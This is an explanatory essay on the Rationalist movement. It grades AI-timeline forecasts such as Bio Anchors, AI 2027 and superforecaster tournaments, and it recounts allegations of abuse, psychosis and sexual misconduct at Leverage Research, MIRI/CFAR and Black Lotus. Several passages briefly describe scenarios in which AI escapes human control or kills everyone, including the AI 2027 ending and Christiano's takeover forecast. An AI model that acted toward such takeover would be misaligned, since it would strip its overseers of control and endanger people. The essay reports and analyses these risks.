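Rationalists have been predicting when powerful AI would arrive since the 1990s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. Yudkowsky's early dates were far too soon. The movement's most elaborate forecast, from 2020, now looks about twenty years too late, and the movement's forecasts since 2021 have come closer. These forecasts are all about how fast AI would improve, which is a separate question from whether it will kill everyone. No answer to that question has been tested yet.

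### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

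The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

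Suppose Ana gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%, while Ben is certain that all three will happen. The first two happen and the third doesn't:

Ana: (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6²) / 3 ≈ 0.15

Ben: (0² + 0² + 1²) / 3 ≈ 0.33

They favored the same outcome every time, but Ben's one confident mistake leaves him with a worse score than if he had always said 50%. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's score on average. If Ana believes something is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, she can expect 0.25.

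These methods came from outside the Rationalist movement. Psychologists were measuring calibration by the 1970s. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that they generally did worse than simple rules such as assuming that trends will continue. From 2011 he led a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, and he called the most accurate 2% of his volunteers "superforecasters". Rationalists took up his methods and applied them to their own lives as well as to politics. From 2014 Alexander published a list of predictions most years, gave each a probability, and later graded them publicly.

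### Bets and forecasting sites

The movement's circle contributed more to prediction markets. A share in one of these markets pays $1 if an event happens. If the share costs 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Hanson was promoting these markets around 1990, well before LessWrong existed, and later devised a formula that lets them work with only a few traders.

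On Metaculus, which the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin helped to found in 2015, users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into one forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Manifold, which opened in 2021, uses play money and lets anyone start a market on almost anything. Its founders got some of their first funding from a grants programme that Alexander ran for his readers.

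Public bets are older than any of these sites, but Rationalists have used them in unusual ways. Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Let q be the chance that it does. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if:

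100 > 200 × (1 − q), so q > 0.5

But Yudkowsky also has the use of the money for about thirteen years, at an interest rate of roughly 5.5% above inflation. Someone who wanted a loan might accept those terms even if they feared AI much less, so the bet is a poor guide to Yudkowsky's probability.

Other bets have failed to settle arguments because of their wording. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that within three years image generators could draw five difficult scenes, including a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He declared victory after three months but had to withdraw the claim when readers objected that the pictures didn't match the descriptions. He won in 2025 with a newer model.

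AI systems now do much of this work. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI forecasters do on less traditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Early dates and a spreadsheet error

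Yudkowsky's early deadline of 2010 for a self-improving AI was as much a plan as a forecast, but he also made plain predictions. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it never came close. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued on the EA Forum in 2022 that this record was a reason to defer to Yudkowsky less. Yudkowsky objected to being judged by views he had held when he was very young and had since renounced. His age excuses the early predictions, but without them his record is short, because he has rarely published dates since.

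MIRI looked into how other people's predicted dates for AI had fared. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Kaj Sotala studied 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, which suggests that people choose a date soon enough to be exciting but too distant for them to be proved wrong soon. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

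That second finding was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that grew out of MIRI, noticed that the public data did not show who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person made their prediction, and they agreed she was right. People kept repeating the finding for years. The clustering of dates was still a good reason to distrust anyone who offered a date without a method.

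### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy supplied a method in 2020. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explained the approach for general readers. Its main steps are:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra assumed that an AI would need a model about ten times as large, in case digital brains are less efficient.
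2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. Training works by trial and error, so the cost depends on whether each attempt at a task takes a second, a week or a year.
3. Make other estimates from different starting points, such as all the computation that animal brains have performed in the course of evolution, and give more weight to the more plausible ones.
4. Project how quickly chips will get cheaper, algorithms will improve and companies will spend more.
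5. Find the year in which the computation that a company can afford reaches the computation it needs. Repeating this with many possible values gives a probability for each year.

In 2021 the training run would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

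In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander examined what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. She was right that AI would improve mainly because companies used more computing power, and she came close on how much they would spend. But she expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the true figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition, and had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

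Cotra therefore expected effective computation to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. The distance between the best AI of 2020 and her target was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At a constant rate of growth, covering it takes:

At 3.6 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

At 10.7 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

This is simpler than Cotra's model, in which growth slows, but it shows how one bad estimate can move the date by a decade. A later analyst put corrected numbers into an updated version of the model and got 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already brought her median forward to 2040.

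Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in 2021. He didn't believe that anyone could work out what AI would need by comparing it with biology, and he expected new discoveries to make the calculation irrelevant. He was right that Cotra's date was too late but wrong about the reason, since no such discovery has replaced the kind of AI she was extrapolating from. However, he had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find faster ones first.

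### The mathematics olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky also debated Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences. Christiano expected AI to improve quickly but smoothly, with a visible build-up before anything dramatic, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. They had trouble finding a question about the next few years on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

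In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. On this question alone the Brier scores are:

Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85

Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71

Both forecasts were bad, though Yudkowsky's was less so. He gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought their views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one.

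However, DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point in 2024, so the medal doesn't show that AI improves in jumps. The progress looks like the gradual build-up that Christiano expected. He had also given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved it in 2025.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of the future without a formal model, predicting each year from the one before and stopping at 2026.

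Much of what Kokotajlo predicted came true, including chatbots that ordinary people would talk to for fun, training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on exports of AI chips, and systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. His worst miss was expecting AI propaganda to divide the internet into closed political territories. So far, the propaganda has been much less effective.

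Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story, because Kokotajlo attached few probabilities to its details. Readers who know what happened will also notice its hits more easily than its misses. Even so, few people in 2021 were describing anything like the chatbot boom, and the story had given Kokotajlo a reputation by the time he made a more ambitious forecast.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and started the AI Futures Project. On 3 April 2025 the group released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027. Its AIs then speed up AI research, and the company has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AI kills everyone, while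 in the other, the company slows down and keeps control of the AI.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but most of them thought it would probably take longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. In the announcement, which reached far fewer people than the title, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile of speed, with about a one in five chance of things going faster.

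### The curve behind the scenario

The timeline model behind AI 2027 relied heavily on METR's "time horizon". METR gives AIs software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon had been doubling every few months, and the forecasters estimated when it would reach the level of a superhuman programmer.

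The main dispute is over the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a large share of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation about self-improving computers used the same kind of series.

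A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption at length. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found it badly justified and complained that the forecasters had hardly checked the model against past data. One consequence is easy to work out. Thirteen doublings take an AI from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, and forty doublings would take it there from tasks of about seven millionths of a second:

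| Starting horizon | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 59 months | 34 months |
| 7 millionths of a second | 180 months | 44 months |

On the superexponential curve, assuming that today's AI is more than a hundred million times worse delays the predicted outcome by less than a year. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and very little on how good AI already is.

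Eli Lifland, who led the work on timelines, revised the model in June 2025 to meet some of these objections, though titotal thought most of them still applied. Lifland defended the curve as plausible because people who can manage a year-long project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may need fewer new skills than earlier ones. He also thought it better to publish the least bad model available than to give a date with no reasoning behind it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the EA Forum, defends the forecast's value but accepts much of titotal's criticism. Its writer had already tried the model with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

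The forecasters had also publicly shared a graph showing a curve that their model hadn't produced. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) acknowledged the error and found that the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve.

The model did well in its first year, but that does little to show who was right about the curve, because the two curves separate later. After ten months the accelerating curve produces 2.4 doublings and the steady one 2.2, so the predicted horizons differ by only about 12%.

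### Longer, then much shorter

The same review compared the scenario's other numbers with events. AI 2027 had AIs scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. It had the leading company's yearly revenue reaching $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace. Superintelligence at the end of 2027 would have been 33 months after publication, and at that pace it would take:

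33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or until mid-2029

The average hid a serious shortfall. AI's speedup of software research was only about 17% of what the scenario had led readers to expect, and the whole explosion depends on that speedup.

The forecasters had already moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to the AI Futures Project's updates. The milestones have also changed. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later milestone, reached when the company would do better with AIs alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

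| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date | Lifland's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and coding agents had become very popular. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They began using company revenue and the speed-up that programmers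 got from AI alongside time horizons, but their dates barely moved.

The November change was much bigger. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined index of tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. That gives a speed-up due to AI of roughly:

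1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

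Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model, limited to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. But these methods are not independent, since several start from METR's figures. The forecasters also admitted that they had published quickly and couldn't yet explain why their model had been so wrong.

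METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR thought that growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the speed-up, but the public version of the report leaves out its evidence for this. The 80% figure was explicitly a guess.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings and then raised two further objections. Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. More importantly, the report is about AI research. An AI that is superb at designing AI might still need data from law offices, factories and hospitals before it could beat the experts there, and METR had no evidence on how long that would take.

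Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement produces enough further improvement when the supply of chips is fixed. Epoch AI's October test, in which models fell far short of a human researcher's invention, also suggests caution about whether AI will automate AI research soon.

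Christiano once represented the moderate position, but his views have shifted more than almost anyone's. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September 2026 there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. By November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he thought that AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, a forecast that will be easy to check at the end of 2027.

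### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, provided the best comparison with outsiders. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and disease. They exchanged arguments in teams and could win money for accurate short-term forecasts and for reasoning that persuaded others. The institute hoped the two groups would converge.

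The forecasters hardly changed their estimates. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters' doubts that advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap, because they raised their figure to just 1% when asked to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070.

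Alexander, who had put the risk at 33%, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the study could have been designed to make him sweat, because he had always said that people should usually defer to well-motivated experts and to forecasters with good records, and here both groups disagreed with him. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% but no further, citing the experience of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI who had taken part. McCluskey had met nobody there with much knowledge of machine learning, and many of the superforecasters he argued with assumed that recent progress was hype.

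The experts weren't a neutral sample either, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their higher figure therefore partly reflects the movement's own views. Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend heavily on wording. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their median answer was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another.

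By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
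| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but their forecast for the olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters had misjudged AI in particular rather than being pessimistic about all technology.

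Outsiders have kept underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in its continuing survey how long a task AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records that a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals, and superforecasters said 2047. In an earlier round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

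### Speed, kind of system and catastrophe

Since 2021, Rationalists and their allies have predicted the speed of AI progress better than most outsiders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, making it one of the most accurate forecasts. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation, and had argued for short timelines, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he also reported his own failures, including a forecast that gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

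People who always say advanced AI is coming soon will look good whenever progress is fast, and the movement has many of them. The early Yudkowsky was one, and he was wrong for a decade. Kokotajlo's record is more impressive because he wrote two detailed forecasts, four years apart, and both did well. But he is only one forecaster, people noticed him after his first success, and neither forecast has yet been tested on an intelligence explosion. Most forecasters also deserve credit for the more ordinary prediction that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, which Todd found to be correct.

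The movement was worse at predicting what kind of AI would arrive. AI came from huge amounts of text and computing power rather than from the small team Yudkowsky had imagined. Cotra and Kokotajlo both foresaw this, but by 2020 language models already existed and were improving with size. MIRI had spent much of the previous decade on mathematics for a different kind of machine. Its warnings about AI predate the systems that people now apply them to.

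No forecast has tested the probability of catastrophe. Humanity's survival so far is hardly evidence against people who expected the danger to come with superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Even survival until 2100 would not settle the tournament's disagreement. A superforecaster gives survival a probability of 0.9962, as far as AI is concerned, and an expert gives it 0.97:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

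Someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand would favour the superforecaster by only 1.03 to 1. Survival would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who had put the risk at 90%.

A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress can't validate a forecast of its danger either. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI was. Later forecasts still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%, while a group of leading AI models put it at 12.3%. The models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but neither the models nor human forecasters have a track record on this one.

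The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people for a longer discussion, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

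## Charges of cult-like behaviour and abuse, 2016–2026

Some people who believe that AI could end the world have built their work, homes and friendships around preventing it. Former members of a few small groups that lived this way have described sexual abuse, psychotic episodes and a fear of catching demons from colleagues, and some outsiders call the whole movement a cult. The evidence that particular groups harmed their members is good, but the evidence that the movement itself is a cult is much weaker. Nobody has measured whether people in the movement are harmed more often than people in similar communities.

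### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. He planned to improve the world by first understanding how people's minds work. Tallinn gave him $100,000 and Thiel later gave several hundred thousand more. At its peak, Leverage and its offshoots had almost 45 people. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 LessWrong post, estimates that about half of them lived in the organisation's building in Oakland.

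Anders's main technique was "charting". A person draws their beliefs and actions as boxes joined by arrows, looks for the belief behind an unwanted behaviour and tries to change it. Laurenson, in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, describes how it worked for Nevin Freeman, an early employee who felt anxious whenever he passed strangers in the street. He and a colleague traced the anxiety to his beliefs about how society labels some people creepy. They discussed those beliefs until he no longer held them, and he felt a wave of calm.

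This resembles ordinary therapy, except that Leverage's paid staff had sessions with a "trainer" who also judged their work and so had power over their careers. Anders was also under pressure to produce results, because in 2017 he had promised Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of their fields within three years.

That year the researchers took up "bodywork", in which a practitioner touched or stood near someone to reach hidden parts of their mind. People had headaches, nausea and panic attacks afterwards. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the main practitioners, called a meeting about the dangers and recommended slowing down. She says Anders rebuked her for making colleagues less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought her group was trying to monopolise bodywork.

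Researchers came to believe that harmful mental "objects", which some called demons, could spread from one person to another. One group told a member, Tee Barnett, that he was passing them on and asked him to avoid a good friend. He refused and left the group. Freeman suggested testing whether people could really sense one another at a distance, by putting someone behind a wall and asking whether anyone was there. Colleagues brought him examples they found convincing, but he could always think of an ordinary explanation.

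Anders broke up the organisation in June 2019. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published an essay of more than 8,000 words about her time there. She wrote that she had spent months in near-constant terror of mental invasion, had prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons, and had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. She said a supervisor had told her there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived.

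Leverage responded with an inquiry, which interviewed 15 people and reported in 2022. Most described their experience as positive overall, but the inquiry concluded that three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences. The true number could be higher, because people with the worst memories had little reason to take part in an inquiry run by people close to Leverage. Crotteau and another former researcher told Laurenson that the inquiry was a whitewash.

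Curzi also believed that at least one colleague had suffered a psychotic break. Laurenson found little evidence of this, and the person Curzi most likely meant denies it, but Oliver Habryka, who once interned at Leverage, says that several people clearly had psychotic breaks. Professional fact-checkers checked Laurenson's article, but she is a close friend of one of her main sources and writes that she has sensed seemingly demonic things herself. Her account of who did what therefore deserves more trust than her sympathy for the idea that the researchers had discovered something real.

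Anders told her that the worst thing he had done was to hide a relationship with one colleague from another, an employee of his with whom he was also involved. He still runs a much smaller Leverage, which studies the history of science. Its staff have defined jobs and don't live together.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

After Curzi's essay appeared, one commentator wrote that established Rationalist communities had excellent norms against what it described. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around those two organisations.

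By Taylor's account, MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI soon, made much of their research secret, and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, in case discussing it made AI come sooner. After more than a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to believe that she could destroy the world with "subtle mental movements".

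In October 2017 Taylor took psychedelics, hoping to fix several psychological problems at once, and had a psychotic break. She believed that she was evil and had wrecked parts of the world with demonic powers. She hardly moved for days because she was afraid of hurting someone, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric care. A fifth person, who feared that someone had put a demon inside him, attacked a mental health worker and took her car.

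Taylor did not think MIRI was uniquely harmful. She wrote that ordinary companies also damage their employees, and that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she had left out the real cause. He blamed the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, and said Taylor had belonged to that circle. He alleged that its members urged people to break free of a corrupt society through drugs and gruelling conversations, and discouraged them from seeking treatment for psychosis. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

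Taylor answered him that December in *Occupational Infohazards*, which records how his comment changed readers' minds. The score of her earlier post fell from above 200 to 61 after he commented, while his comment reached 382. The votes show whom LessWrong's readers believed, but they aren't evidence of what made her ill. The two explanations are compatible, since secretive work with the world at stake could leave someone vulnerable to drugs or to alarming friends.

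Nate Soares of MIRI said Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, though he disputed some of her claims about MIRI's plans. CFAR held a meeting at which current and former staff tried to name what people at the organization had kept hidden. Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, found the meeting healing. CFAR's former curriculum director stayed away because he couldn't believe he would be welcome or safe.

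### Sexual misconduct

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader faces allegations of rape. A former member told Brennan that the leader's teaching that everyone is secretly selfish did even more damage than the sexual violations and the pressure to take drugs. It took the member a long time to trust people again.

CFAR's leaders said they acted as soon as they learned of his abuses, and admitted they should have noticed sooner. In *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter accused them of noticing abuse and tolerating it. Salamon denied this but said she should have been "much quicker on the uptake". She added that nobody she knew of was putting in the time needed to protect a community of many hundreds.

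*Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023) brought such complaints to a much wider audience. Huet's report for Bloomberg Businessweek follows Sonia Joseph, who discovered the movement at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. When Joseph later joined the scene, one man introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait", meaning bait for Rationalists. She heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, but the people she asked dismissed these as minor flaws compared with the threat from AI. She then accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and reported him to the San Francisco police. She says people questioned her mental health to discredit her, and she moved to Canada. She asked Bloomberg not to name the man because she feared retaliation, so readers can't compare her account with his.

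The excuse Joseph heard is a crude expected-value argument that losing a researcher who might help save humanity would do more harm than whatever he did to one person. The calculation is poor even on its own terms, because it leaves out the work of the people he drives away, who may also be AI researchers, as Joseph was.

A month before Huet's report, TIME published similar accusations about effective altruism. Julia Wise, who handles complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the magazine she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Her team objected that TIME had misrepresented how the team responds to them. A board member of the centre's parent charity resigned after saying he was one of the men in the article. The Rationalists have no comparable central office. An organiser can ban someone from a meetup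 or workshop, but can't stop him from meeting newcomers elsewhere.

### Brennan's explanation

Brennan, a Rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with Leverage, Black Lotus, the Zizians and similar groups. They included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably made people more candid, but they make it harder for Brennan to judge the movement as an outsider would.

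In Brennan's account, the Sequences seem to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can solve their problems and help shape humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems, and many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised or nearly homeless. They were easier to mistreat and had fewer places to go if they left.

Fear of human extinction makes these problems worse. Someone who expects AI to cause it may see no point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but most people can't get a job in AI safety. Some attach themselves to any group that offers a part in saving the world. Others try to repair their own minds first, because they think their depression or procrastination is preventing them from helping.

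Some Rationalist groups discussed psychology at great length. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. At Leverage, people practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

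Isolation kept outsiders from correcting these mistakes. When a follower objected to the behaviour of Black Lotus's leader, the leader would ask several others to speak to the objector. If only one of them took his side, he sent that one. Leverage provided its staff with meals, housing, therapy and friends, which isolated them, mostly by accident. Other Rationalists made this worse by expecting staff to defend Leverage at parties, so staff went to fewer parties.

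Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the beliefs themselves for the damage, whereas academics often treat the beliefs of such groups as excuses for coercion. Rationalists admire people who follow an argument to its conclusion and act on it, even if that means breaking rules. This can make them right before everyone else, as many were about the coronavirus, but it also removes the ordinary caution that protects people from a bad argument. Taylor told Brennan that some Rationalists still hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

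Brennan also looked at groups that avoided these problems, whose members had a practical way of finding out when they were wrong. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the movement's first group house. He believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Leverage's cryptocurrency team also fared better than the researchers who spent their days examining one another. CFAR tested new exercises on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

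This pattern is plausible, but Brennan chose the cases after learning how they had turned out. A group may also turn inward because it is already failing and has achieved nothing else. CFAR is a less clear success than Brennan suggests, since Taylor says that Salamon "debugged" people she had power over, and that staff mixed such sessions with decisions about who should leave. Either way, it would be sensible to follow Brennan's main advice, which is to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to distrust any long chain of reasoning that concludes that it is acceptable to hurt people.

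### The comparison with religion

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, has analysed Roko's basilisk as "implicit religion", a secular belief that serves some of the functions of a religious one. The people who argued about it were mostly atheists, but they had imagined an all-powerful judge who punishes the dead for what they failed to do. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued more broadly in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that writers such as Ray Kurzweil had adopted the structure of Jewish and Christian prophecies, in which a flawed world ends and the saved receive new bodies.

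Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, was harsher in The New York Times in 2025. He said cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore present problems by fixing their attention on a fantastical future.

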